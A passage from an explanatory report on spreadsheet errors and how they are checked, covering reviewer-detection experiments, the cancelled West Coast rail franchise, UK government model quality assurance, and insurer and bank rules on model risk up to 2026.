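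Nearly a tenth of the e-mails, 68,979 in about 15 months, had a spreadsheet attached or mentioned one. Of these, 4,140 (6%) contained a word such as "error", "mistake" or "incorrect", and 14,084 (20%) contained words about updates or changes. Hermans and Murphy-Hill had the impression that staff treated spreadsheet problems as common and not urgent.

Counting uses of the word "error" in e-mails is a crude method because, as Schmitz and Jannach (2016) noticed in *Finding Errors in the Enron Spreadsheet Corpus*, the word often appears in standard disclaimers. They looked instead for two versions of the same file that differed in only a few formulas, since a small change might be a correction. In one exchange, a sender explained that a colleague had pointed out an error and attached a new version, in which `=D4*1500` had become `=D10*1500`. In another file, the builder had forgotten to multiply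 a column by the price of gas.

After inspecting about 200 files and a few dozen e-mail conversations, Schmitz and Jannach had confirmed 28 errors that gave wrong results. Fourteen were mechanical, nine were errors of logic and five were omissions. The researchers found nearly all of them by comparing a file with a corrected version, which means somebody at Enron had already noticed the error. The collection therefore cannot show how many errors went unnoticed.

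### How many errors people find

Experimenters can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors in a spreadsheet and counting how many each participant finds. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) reports that participants found an average of 60% of the errors across nine experiments with more than 1,000 people. Powell and colleagues point out that most participants in such experiments have had no training in finding errors. Professional reviewers may therefore do better.

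Experience with spreadsheets does not seem to help much in finding errors. In a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, 65 people with an average of almost seven years of spreadsheet experience found only 37% of 15 planted errors. More than half noticed that a formula omitted a variable, but only 15% noticed a number stored as text. Galletta and colleagues had earlier found that people who knew accounting caught more errors, while people who knew spreadsheets worked faster but did not catch more. In another of Galletta's experiments, participants who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the results.

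Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, avoided this problem by using 44 spreadsheets in which business students had forecast a company's income and made 97 mistakes of their own. Other students, each checking one spreadsheet, found 54 of the mistakes (56%), close to the average for planted errors. They caught 69% of slips in carrying out a correct plan, but only 48% of the mistakes that came from a wrong plan.

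In Panko's 1999 experiment, people working alone found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports that the gain came from the errors that individuals found hardest to detect. Discussion probably contributed little to it. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), the researchers took students who had worked alone, formed every possible group of three on paper, and counted the errors that at least one member had corrected. On average, these groups corrected 81% of the errors.

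If each reviewer finds 60% of errors and reviewers miss errors independently, three reviewers together should find 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of them. Real groups fall well short of that because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

### Automatic checkers

Excel has a built-in error checker, and companies sell more elaborate ones. These programs flag suspicious cells, and some also draw maps. Tests of them have produced wildly different results:

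| Test | Errors | Flagged or found by software | Found by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon and O'Hara, 2001 | 17 planted in a company's spreadsheet | 27% to 84%, depending on the program | Not compared |
| Anderson, 2004 | 15 planted | 27%, average of 11 programs | 37% |
| Powell and colleagues, 2008 | 4,855 faulty cells in 50 working files | 36%, by Spreadsheet Professional's tests | Not compared |
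| Aurigemma and Panko, 2010 | 97 natural mistakes by students | 0.5%, by Excel's checker and Spreadsheet Professional | 56% |

Much of the difference between these results comes from the kind of error tested. In Anderson's test, the programs caught 82% of numbers stored as text, which most people overlooked, but none of the typing errors in the data. In Aurigemma and Panko's test, 84% of the mistakes were in the builder's plan, and a wrong plan can produce a regular formula. Nixon and O'Hara's high scores are weaker evidence because Nixon planted the errors and then, for most of the programs, judged whether they had been found.

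Aurigemma and Panko's test favored the programs. Five students already knew where the errors were and only had to decide whether a program's warning would have helped a reviewer. Across 97 errors and two programs, the students made 970 judgments and said yes five times, all from the same student. The test left out maps, which may be the most useful feature of such programs.

In the 50-file audit by Powell and colleagues, maps revealed 44% of the separate mistakes, and Spreadsheet Professional's warnings revealed another 34%. Reading the remaining formulas revealed only 18%. These shares overstate the software's advantage, because the auditors used it first and read the formulas last. They also exclude any mistakes that every method missed. In addition, 38% of the mistakes were numbers typed into formulas, which software can spot easily.

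The warnings by themselves were unreliable. Spreadsheet Professional issued 62,719 warnings, 90% of them for cells with no error, and it gave no warning for 64% of the faulty cells. However, when it warned that a formula referred to a blank cell, there was a 90% chance of a real error.

Aurigemma and Panko suspect that Powell's auditors read too quickly, since programmers who inspect more than 100 to 200 lines of code an hour miss more errors. The typical file had between 105 and 193 different formulas, depending on how the program counted copied formulas, so 3.25 hours was not unreasonable, though it would have been far too little for the largest file, which had more than 4,000. A better objection is that the auditors never spoke to the people who built the spreadsheets, which made it hard to detect when a spreadsheet's plan was wrong.

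Auditors have mixed feelings about such tools. *Auditing spreadsheets* (Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with eight auditors from one large Dutch firm about a checking program called PerfectXL. Five of the eight liked its maps, but only three were positive about its risk ratings. One said that if a sheet is green, "then it will be correct", but the program misses errors of logic, so a green sheet can still be wrong. The auditors had seen only a presentation because the program was not finished. Hermans had founded the company developing it.

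### A commercial audit, step by step

Commercial audits of important models are the nearest equivalent to the team inspections that Panko recommends. Suppose lenders to a power station want somebody to check its financial model, which has 2,000 different formulas. An audit might run like this:

1. The builder takes a team of reviewers through the model and explains what each part does. Otherwise they can check the arithmetic but not whether a formula matches the loan agreement.
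2. The reviewers map each sheet with software to find formulas that break a pattern.
3. Each reviewer reads every different formula alone, at about 100 an hour and for about an hour at a time, because people miss more when they go faster or get tired. That comes to 20 hours per person.
4. They change the inputs and see whether the results move as expected. Powell's team found that this revealed few errors in its sample, partly because many spreadsheets had no clear inputs and outputs. It should work better in a model with one main result.
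5. The team combines its lists, discards false alarms and grades the remaining errors by seriousness.
6. The builder corrects the model and the reviewers check the new version. This may take several rounds, as it did at Mercer.

In the commercial inspections that Aurigemma and Panko describe, teams of three to five people spent about 50 hours per person, or 150 to 250 hours in total. Croll put the time for audits in the City of London at 25 to several hundred hours. Staff at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam needed 25 to 75 hours for a spreadsheet of moderate size.

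No company could inspect every file this way. Panko cites a 2011 study that found 65,806 spreadsheets on the department servers of two organizations. Even at the 3.25 hours per file that Powell's auditors took, checking them all would take more than 200,000 hours, or about a century of one person's work.

### What remains after inspection

If 2% of formulas are wrong, a model with 200 different formulas would contain four errors on average. A reviewer who finds 60% of them would leave 1.6, and a second reviewer who finds 60% of the remaining errors would leave 0.64.

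This is too optimistic, because the errors that the first reviewer missed are likely to be the hard ones. Suppose half of the errors are easy, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each, while the other half are hard, and the chance is 30%. One reviewer still finds 60% of the errors on average. Two find 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall, and three find 83%, the same share as Panko's groups. These figures are invented, but they fit both measurements.

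| Inspections | Errors left, if misses are unrelated | Chance of at least one | Errors left, if some errors are hard | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 98% | 4.0 | 98% |
| One | 1.6 | 80% | 1.6 | 80% |
| Two | 0.64 | 47% | 1.0 | 63% |
| Three | 0.26 | 23% | 0.69 | 50% |

Under the more realistic assumption, a model is still more likely than not to contain an error after two people have inspected it. The table also assumes that nobody makes a new mistake while correcting an old one. Software companies reduce faults to about one or two per 1,000 lines of code, but they test far more than most spreadsheet builders do.

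Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they have missed if they work separately and keep separate lists. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 60%, so the 12 errors on the first list would be 60% of a total of about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain, or more if both tend to overlook the same kind of error. Panko regrets that auditors of working spreadsheets have not published the figures needed for this calculation. Powell's team had two researchers separately audit each of its 25 files but reported only their combined findings.

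### Failures reported up to 2026

Inspecting formulas does not catch failures that have other causes. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, sorted 121 publicly reported failures from 1995 to 2026 into 12 categories. Only 35 (29%) were errors of formula or logic. Another 36 were mistakes in typing, copying, sorting or moving data.

The best-known formula error of the past 15 years outside banking is in a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The paper reported that growth falls sharply once a country's public debt passes 90% of GDP, and governments cited it to justify spending cuts. An averaging formula left out five countries, though critics also disputed other parts of the method. A cell-by-cell inspection could have found the omission.

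In other cases a reviewer would have needed to check the data. Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced in 2024 that it had lost about $92 million because of a wrong date in the calculation of its benchmark index. In 2026 Sutter County in California received about $105 million of state education money instead of $25 million because a row had shifted in the spreadsheet used to distribute it, much as TransAlta's rows had in 2003. The county noticed the overpayment and returned it.

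In 12 cases the harm came from information hidden in a file, which correct calculations would not have prevented. In 2022, hidden rows in a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants. Eight of the 12 cases date from 2020 or later.

Thorne and Collins count 42 failures since 2020 and 16 before 2010. The difference does not show that spreadsheets are getting worse, because the collection depends on press reports and the researchers searched separately for cases since mid-2024. The counts also cannot show whether inspection works, since errors that a reviewer caught in time rarely make the news.

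### Company-wide control software

Some companies buy software that finds the spreadsheets on their network, restricts who can open them and records every change. In principle this should catch an unapproved change like the one at Fannie Mae, or a number typed over a formula. It would not reveal an error already in the file when the company approved it. According to Rittweger and Langan, Butler has argued that even SpACE, the British tax office's checking program, would have exposed the links to John Rusnak's computer in Allfirst's exchange-rate spreadsheet. He is probably right, but Rusnak's colleagues could see the links without software once they had the file.

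There is very little evidence that such software reduces errors. In 2009 Powell's team wrote that nobody had done research outside the laboratory on ways to prevent errors in working spreadsheets or limit the harm they do. Seven years later, Schalkwijk and colleagues called the research on checking tools "rather limited" and its conclusions contradictory. In their interviews, they collected opinions about a program but did not measure its effect on errors. Powell's team suggested auditing spreadsheets from many organizations to see whether those with better practices had fewer errors. A fairer test of control software would be to audit a company's spreadsheets before and after installation and compare them with those of a similar company that did not buy the software.

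Such a study would also have to check whether staff followed the rules. Rittweger and Langan cite a 1992 survey of 107 information systems executives. Where companies had rules or guidelines for auditing staff-built software, the executives reported full compliance only 10% of the time.

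## Checks demanded of insurers, banks and government departments, 2011 to 2025

Companies that ignored their own rules on staff-built software seldom had to explain themselves to outsiders. This began to change for British insurers in 2011, when their regulator started asking how they controlled the spreadsheets behind their capital figures. Within two years, the Treasury was asking government departments similar questions, and an international committee was asking them of the largest banks.

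### Insurers' capital models

Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, took effect in 2016. It requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but about one year in 200. The insurer can calculate the amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with its own model, which may give a lower figure.

Because insurers needed approval to use their own models, the Financial Services Authority had more influence than its staff had when giving conference talks on spreadsheets. In December 2009 it sent a questionnaire, partly about data, to every insurer that planned to use its own model, according to the Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *FSA Solvency II*. In September 2011 it began a full review of the data behind the models. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which took over supervising insurers in 2013, finished the review in June 2015.

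The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Solvency II* (2016) sets out the results of data checks at more than 50 firms. Each firm audited its own data and sent the findings to the regulator. For some firms, the regulator then chose a few important figures, asked the firm to trace them from their source to the model, and judged whether the audit had tested the places where a serious error was most likely.

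The regulator published interim findings in September 2012, when most of its evidence came from general insurers and it had yet to review many life insurers. *FSA interim report on IMAP data review findings* (2012), a summary by the consulting actuaries Milliman, describes spreadsheet use as widespread, "often with no controls". Many firms had a policy on end-user computing but followed it poorly or not at all.

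Where a spreadsheet mattered to the capital figure, the regulator said it would look for:

- reasonableness checks on the results
- validation of the inputs
- review by a colleague
- limits on who could open or change the file
- control over changes and new versions
- plans for recovering from a disaster
- documentation

PwC had recommended nearly all of these controls to American companies in 2004, but an insurer without them might now fail to win approval for its model. The regulator did not make the list a rule, and described its findings as separate from formal guidance.

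Many firms had tried to reduce typing mistakes by linking their spreadsheets or automating them with macros. Life Insurance International reports the regulator's worry that this could replace one problem with another. A linked spreadsheet usually passes on a number without the date of its last update. If the claims team's file sends the capital team a figure of £40 million for expected flood claims, for example, the capital team cannot tell whether its colleagues calculated it last week or last year.

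Many insurers seem to have known little about the regulator's interest in spreadsheets. ClusterSeven, Baxter's software company, surveyed the industry in 2012. The Actuarial Post's *Spreadsheets light up on the insurance risk radar* reports that 32% of respondents had not heard of any Solvency II statement on spreadsheets, and another 37% knew of the regulator's 2011 document but not what was in it. ClusterSeven stood to gain from alarming its customers, but the answers are plausible because people do not usually exaggerate how little they know about their regulator.

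### Lookups that lose records

The final report of 2016 is more specific about how errors arise. An insurer's model depends on matching lists from different systems, such as a list of insured buildings and a table of flood risks by region. The regulator calls this matching a "join" and warns that badly designed joins can drop records, particularly when staff use Excel's VLOOKUP function. VLOOKUP takes a code from one list, searches for it in another and returns the figure next to it.

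An invented insurer covers three buildings and wants to know what a severe flood would cost:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Building | Sum insured | Region | Loss rate | Loss |
| 2 | Bristol | £10 million | SW | 5% | £0.5 million |
| 3 | Carlisle | £5 million | NW | 10% | £0.5 million |
| 4 | Hull | £20 million | YH | 12% | £2.4 million |
| 5 | Total | £35 million | | | £3.4 million |

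The loss rates come from an outside company's table in columns G and H, which lists the regions as NW, SW and YKH. The insurer writes Yorkshire and the Humber as YH, so the formula `=VLOOKUP(C4,G:H,2,FALSE)` finds no match and returns an error. If the analyst has set Excel to replace errors with zero, to keep the sheet tidy, Hull's loss is counted as zero and the total falls to £1 million.

Leaving out the word FALSE is worse, because Excel then accepts an approximate match and uses the last code before YH in the alphabet, SW. Hull gets Bristol's 5%, and the total comes to a believable £2 million. Adding up the sums insured for the buildings that have an exact match would expose the problem, because they total £15 million and the portfolio is £35 million.

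One insurer applied risk data for a single place to buildings in several places, which caused what the Prudential Regulation Authority calls a substantial error in the insurer's capital figure, even though the codes may all have matched. Another insurer checked its bond records against an outside data supplier, but the records had originally come from that supplier, so the two agreed even when both were wrong. The staff at Allfirst who took their exchange rates from John Rusnak's computer also lacked an independent source.

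Firms struggled to describe how their data moved. Many sent the regulator diagrams that left out these joins. Others wrote sentences such as "data is validated to ensure it complies with standards", which do not describe the check. Some had to repeat their audits because they had not tested the steps where errors were most likely or most harmful, and in a handful of cases the new audit revealed significant problems.

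The regulator judged that insurers had improved steadily since 2012. In its later remarks on spreadsheets it no longer mentioned firms with no controls, which suggests some progress, but it did not say how many firms had put controls in place. Spreadsheets remained common in capital models. The regulator had no view on whether insurers should use them, because it considered them a form of IT and "all IT needs to be appropriately controlled".

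### The West Coast rail contest

On 3 October 2012, three weeks after the regulator published its interim findings on insurers, the British government cancelled a competition to run trains between London and Glasgow. The Department for Transport had found errors in how it had used a financial model.

Virgin had run the line since 1997. The new contract was to last 13 years and four months, and four bidders competed mainly on how much they would pay the government. In August the department chose First Group, which offered payments worth £5.5 billion in present value, £600 million more than Virgin's.

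A bidder could win such a contest by forecasting far too many passengers, then walk away when they did not appear. Train operators are separate companies with little capital of their own, so an owner loses little if the operator fails. The department could therefore make the owner promise a subordinated loan, which would absorb losses if revenue fell short. Riskier bids needed larger loans.

The Department for Transport had no method for calculating the loan when it invited bids in January 2012, according to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012). It had no time to build one, so officials used a model that colleagues had built for internal discussions about adjusting the operator's payments when the economy did badly. Nobody checked the model further for this new purpose.

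The calculation was supposed to work like this:

1. The department's advisers lower the bidder's forecasts where they look too optimistic.
2. The model runs the adjusted forecasts through 500 possible futures for the economy and counts how often the train company goes bust.
3. If it goes bust in more than 4.4% of them, or 22 futures, the department adds a loan and runs the model again.
4. The loan rises until the company fails in no more than 22 futures.

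Officials gave bidders a one-page "ready reckoner" of results calculated with the model, but not the model itself, because they thought bidders would challenge its assumptions. A bidder with a 5% profit margin needed no loan if the advisers cut its forecasts by up to £160 million, spread evenly over the contract. For larger cuts, the loan was 60% of the amount above £160 million, so a cut of £400 million would have required a loan of £144 million.

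### Real prices, nominal prices

The department's most basic error was in handling inflation. The model converted forecasts from nominal terms (the money of each future year) to real terms (2010 prices), but never converted the answer back. Officials read the result as nominal, as though £1 were worth the same in 2010 and the 2020s. With inflation at 3% a year, a loss of £100 million in 2010 prices would be about £143 million in 2022 prices.

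For First Group, the ready reckoner gave a loan of £252 million. The accounting firm PwC calculated that it should have been about £355 million, or 41% more. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) puts the understatement at nearly 50%, with the exact figure depending on when the losses fall. The two terms are easy to confuse, and one of the inquiry's own formal findings has them the wrong way round.

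The department also used two different figures for the elasticity of rail revenue, which measures how strongly revenue responds to changes in national income. It used 1.4 in the model, meaning that a 1% fall in national income reduces revenue by about 1.4%, but told bidders it would use 1.8 when adjusting their forecasts. If national income were 5% lower than expected, an operator with the line's 2009–10 revenue of £720 million would lose about £50 million a year at 1.4 and £64 million at 1.8.

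Ernst & Young, which analysed the model for the inquiry, found that using 1.8 throughout would have made some loans two to three times as large. With the loans the department asked for, the train company might have gone bust in about 30% of the 500 futures instead of 4.4%. This assumes that 1.8 was right, but 1.4 came from a later edition of the industry's handbook. Using both was inconsistent, but the inquiry's figures do not show which one the model should have used.

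A committee of officials then changed the loans by hand. At a meeting on 27 June 2012, it departed from the method that the department had promised bidders to follow:

| | First Group | Virgin |
|---|---|---|
| Loan according to the ready reckoner | £252 million | None |
| Loan the department asked for | £190 million | £40 million |

The committee took account of £10 million of capital that First Group had included in its bid, but the rest of the change was a matter of judgment. The committee reduced the loan required for the riskier bid and demanded one from the bidder that needed none. Ministers later received papers with the untrue statement that the department had calculated the loans to keep the chance of failure at 4.4%.

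### Was it a spreadsheet error?

There is little evidence that the West Coast model was a spreadsheet, although the case appears in discussions of spreadsheet risk. The official investigators call it a model or a tool. Channel 4 News' *Rail shambles* (2012), an attempt to piece events together on the day of the cancellation, refers to "the DfT spreadsheet" and explains that bidders submitted their own forecasts in Excel. It wrongly places the inflation problem in First Group's bid.

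The software made little difference. The formulas did what their builders intended, and a result in 2010 prices may have suited the internal discussions they had in mind. The error came when other people used the result for something else. A "2010 prices" label next to the result might have prevented it, and so might a reviewer who knew how the department planned to use the number. A reviewer who checked every formula without knowing this might have found nothing wrong.

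The department had several reviews, but none examined the model closely. Officials told the Laidlaw Inquiry that colleagues had reviewed the model internally, but no record of a model audit existed. In July 2012 a government team spent three days on the project and gave it a green rating. The team's job did not include checking the calculations, but the rating reassured senior managers. The department did not invite its internal auditors to look at the contest while it was running.

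Virgin complained repeatedly. According to BBC News' *Why all the West Coast bids were wrong*, the company had concluded that the ready reckoner was wrong, ignored it and told the department so. Officials found the errors only when they were preparing the department's defence after Virgin went to court.

The cancellation had cost the department about £8.9 million by December 2012, including £1.9 million for running the contest, with the rest spent on legal preparation and reviews. The Public Accounts Committee's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* (2013) puts the eventual cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more, mostly compensation to bidders. The department had saved money by not hiring outside financial advisers for the contest.

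The model was only partly to blame for the £50 million. Ignoring inflation made the loan too small to protect the government properly, but this caused no loss because the contract never began. The department paid compensation because it cancelled, which it did partly because it had treated bidders inconsistently and told them too little. Even if officials had corrected for inflation in June, the committee's changes to the loans would have left the department open to a legal challenge. It is also unclear whether the errors changed the winner. The inquiry formed no view, and the National Audit Office declined to calculate how large the loans should have been.

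Sam Laidlaw, who led the inquiry, sat on the department's board and had attended the meeting that approved the invitation to bid. He also could not search officials' e-mails fully. But Ernst & Young did the technical work, and the National Audit Office, which is independent of government, reached the same conclusions about inflation and the two elasticities.

### A named owner for every model

The government suspected that other departments had similar problems. In October 2012 it asked Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, to review how departments checked their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) defines a model in almost the same words as the American bank supervisors used in 2011, so it also covers many spreadsheets.

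Macpherson's team found hundreds of models influencing government policy. Some forecast the cost of state pensions, and others allocated money among police forces. Many departments already had a colleague review each model, but the amount and kind of checking varied widely and did not always match the risks.

Macpherson's eight recommendations centred on "business critical" models. Each model should have one senior person responsible for it throughout its life. When officials put a model's results to ministers, they should summarize the checks, and the person responsible should confirm that those using the results understood the model's limits. If there was no time for proper checks, officials should say so. The head of each department should confirm in its annual report that a suitable system of checks was in place, and could also confirm that an up-to-date list of its critical models was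 publicly available.

A named owner might well have helped in the West Coast case, because someone who had to sign a statement about the model's limits would at least have had a reason to ask what it was for. The project had no clear senior owner between January and March 2012, and officials decided in about January or February to use the model for the loans. The National Audit Office could not establish who had made that decision.

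Macpherson also wanted analysts to be able to refuse a request when there was too little time or data to do the work well. One department held regular meetings where each modeller had to describe an error and explain what had gone wrong. This is an unusual way to address the overconfidence that Panko found among people who build spreadsheets. The meetings cost very little, but nobody seems to have measured whether they reduce errors.

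HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book* (2015), named after the phrase "analytical quality assurance", gave guidance on how to do the checking. A group from several departments rewrote it for the current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The Aqua Book* (2025), which was published on 1 July 2025. In the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025), an actuary who worked on the new edition says it is meant to help officials design, produce and communicate good analysis. The actuary links this with being open about assumptions and uncertainty, which were the main things missing from the ready reckoner.

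### What departments did

The review led to "lots of immediate activity", according to the Government Actuary's Department's *The Macpherson Review Progress After 5 Years*. Some departments, including the Department for Transport, published lists of their critical models. The department's *DfT register of business critical models* (2020) includes two models that work out how much interest and principal to collect on loans for Crossrail, a new railway under London, and describes both as being "in spreadsheet format". An outsider can therefore learn that the department uses a spreadsheet to decide when to send these bills, though the entry alone does not show that the formulas are right.

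In January 2022, nine years after Macpherson's review, the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted the results:

| What the auditors looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Critical models on departments' central registers | 962 |
| Definitions of a critical model in use | 6 |
| Departments that had published a register | 9 of 17 |
| Sampled critical models with no public information | 45 of 75 |

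The total of 962 is hard to interpret because departments used different definitions, so one might register a spreadsheet that another would leave out. The total may also depend on how carefully each department looked. A department with a short list may have few critical models or may have missed some.

Publication had become more common since 2012, when the government needed a special exercise to find out which models mattered. But about half of the departments had not published a list, and the public could find no information about 60% of the sampled models. Outsiders are useful checkers because they may have a strong reason to look for mistakes, as Virgin did. Departments will not always want to publish a commercial model during a contest, but they could publish it afterwards.

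These figures also measure only paperwork, and do not show whether the models had become more accurate.

### Banks and the Basel principles

The Basel Committee published a draft on risk data in June 2012, a month after JPMorgan withdrew the faulty model behind its London Whale trades. The committee was mainly responding to the financial crisis, when many large banks could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular company failed.

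This is hard when each department keeps its own spreadsheet. Suppose a bank has lent £50 million to a builder called Smith Ltd, has a derivative worth £20 million with the same company under the name "Smith Limited", and holds £30 million of its bonds, listed under a code. A total for "Smith Ltd" comes to £50 million, but the bank could lose £100 million. The formulas that add up each column may all be correct. Insurers had the same problem with lookups.

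According to Life Insurance International, the draft accepted that banks would keep using manual processes and spreadsheets. It said they should have "effective mitigants", such as policies on end-user computing, and apply their controls consistently throughout the business. The British insurance regulator had listed particular checks, but the committee let each bank choose its own.

The committee issued the final version, usually called BCBS 239 by bankers, in January 2013. It contains 14 principles, and the world's most important banks had until January 2016 to comply with those addressed to them. In a progress report of November 2023, the committee found that only two of 31 banks complied fully. A bank can fall short even if its spreadsheets are in good order, because its computer systems do not share data or its reports take too long. In May 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) issued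 its own guide for the banks it supervises, which makes a bank's board responsible for the quality of its risk data.

In December 2021 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Standard Chartered £46.55 million. The bank had made five errors in 2018 and 2019 when reporting to the regulator how much cash it could raise in US dollars in an emergency. In one of them, somebody entered a positive number in a spreadsheet cell that should have held zero or a negative number, and the bank overstated its dollar position by billions. The fine was for weak controls over its reporting and for failing to be open with the regulator, so only part of it can be attributed to the spreadsheet error.

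In 2012 the regulator asked insurers to validate inputs, among other controls. Excel can do this, for example, by rejecting a positive number in a chosen cell. Such a rule would not have caught the error in the Norwegian wealth fund's benchmark, because the date entered was wrong but valid. Someone would have had to compare it with the date the fund was supposed to use.

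## Which spreadsheets count as models, 2023 to 2026

One of Standard Chartered's errors was a wrong entry in a spreadsheet that helped report its dollar position. Few bankers would call that spreadsheet a model. The label matters because banks need to list models in an inventory and have independent reviewers validate them. Since 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and American supervisors have moved in opposite directions on which calculations should be treated this way.

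### Britain's broad definition

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), took effect on 17 May 2024. It defines a model as any quantitative method that turns data into output by applying "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions". The wording is almost the same as in the 2011 American guidance, which required models to produce "quantitative estimates", but the British definition also allows qualitative output, such as a recommendation.

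Several banks questioned the wider wording when the PRA consulted them. In *PS6/23* (2023), its reply to 26 responses, the PRA said it wanted to cover systems such as machine learning that recommends products to customers.

The PRA's guidance also covers spreadsheets that are not models. It groups models, end-user computing applications and calculators together as "quantitative methods". The PRA considers it good practice to test that any method supporting a business decision works correctly and that staff use it correctly. For a model, the bank should also check that it suits the decision and that its assumptions are valid.

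Many spreadsheets are deterministic methods, which follow fixed rules and always give the same answer for the same inputs. When such a method is not a model, the PRA expects "sound and clearly documented management controls". If it is also complex and has a material bearing on business decisions, the bank should consider applying parts of the PRA's model rules too. Several banks feared that this would cover calculations they had never treated as models. The PRA's examples were electronic trading systems and software for detecting financial crime, so a spreadsheet of totals probably needs only the documented controls.

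The statement applies only to banks, building societies and certain investment firms permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA had proposed to include all banks, but it had not yet settled which small ones would qualify for simpler rules. The statement also excludes insurers, whose spreadsheets the regulator had examined since 2011.

At a bank that does have permission, the statement covers every kind of model, including those used to prepare the published accounts and those of overseas subsidiaries. A month after it took effect, a guest writer for UK Finance, the banks' trade body, warned that anyone who thought it did not concern them might get "a nasty surprise".

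Each bank must make at least one senior manager accountable for how it manages models, and must assess itself against the statement every year. Its audit committee should receive a yearly report on the models used in financial reporting, early enough to help the outside auditor plan the audit. In the loan example, before deciding how closely to test the loans, the auditor could learn that nobody had validated the valuation spreadsheet.

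### Two years in practice

Banks have found the statement hard to put into practice. In *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, a letter to banks' chief executives, two PRA directors asked firms to keep working on it and to give priority to fixing any shortcomings (Gerken and Wallis, 2025). They repeated the request about shortcomings a year later in almost the same words (Gerken and Wallis, 2026).

In October 2025 the PRA also held two meetings with 21 firms about applying the statement to AI models. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe inventories that contradicted the firms' policies. For example, a policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity while the inventory listed some as low. Other entries were wrong or missing. The slides concern AI, but banks with inaccurate inventories of their AI models are unlikely to have more accurate ones for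 their spreadsheets.

The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025), which advises banks on model risk, held its own meeting that month with ten banks and building societies. They reported higher costs and many more staff, partly because they had to document additional models and deterministic methods. They still disagreed about what counts as a model, and discussed the incentive to reduce the work by reclassifying models as something else. Participants spoke anonymously, so the summary gives no figures for any bank.

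In April 2026 the PRA told banks with their own capital models to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 instead of an older statement. It listed the change among its "low impact" amendments in *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026). Lagan, in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, calls it a genuine tightening that brings many models of expected loan losses under SS1/23. This probably overstates the change, because SS1/23 already covered models used for financial reporting, which include loan-loss models. The same amendments clarified that a bank does not have to meet SS1/23 before the PRA will let it use its own capital models.

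The PRA has finished its initial review of a first group of banks and plans to finish the rest by the end of 2026, according to the *Prudential Regulation Authority Annual Report 2025/26*. The report does not give the number of banks that fell short.

### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a new text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC issued with Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve now defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that produces "quantitative estimates" by drawing on theories from statistics, economics or finance. The definition excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", and rule-based software not based on such theories.

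| | US, 2011 | Britain, since 2024 | US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Quantitative | Quantitative | Complex and quantitative |
| What it applies | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | The same | Statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Result | Quantitative estimates | Any output, including qualitative | Quantitative estimates |
| Banks | No size limit in the original text | Those with approved capital models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

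The exclusion covers simple arithmetic, not all spreadsheets, so a complex calculation built in Excel is still a model. But supervisors' emphasis has changed. In 2011 they described spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk", and in 2026 they used them as an example of what the guidance excludes.

The OCC also withdrew its 2021 handbook for examiners, which had encouraged banks to list even the simple spreadsheets it called tools. A footnote in the new guidance deals with everything outside the definition of a model, mainly generative AI, which creates text, code or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies left both out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool or system that the guidance does not cover, which would include a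 simple spreadsheet.

The guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it uses many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, links the threshold to the OCC's size limit for community banks. When the FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, it set its own threshold at $1 billion.

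The agencies also promise that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the 2011 guidance was not formally binding either, but its references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure how examiners would treat a departure from it. The new guidance sets no timetable for reviews, whereas the 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, provided the bank tells the people affected about the limitations and considers extra controls.

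Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice, the phrase the OCC used about untested models in 2000. But an examiner who finds an untested spreadsheet cannot criticize the bank just for departing from the guidance and would have to show that the neglect was unsafe or illegal, which is harder.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act still requires a listed bank to have effective controls over any spreadsheet that could cause a material misstatement, whether or not the spreadsheet counts as a model.

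### Three spreadsheets, three definitions

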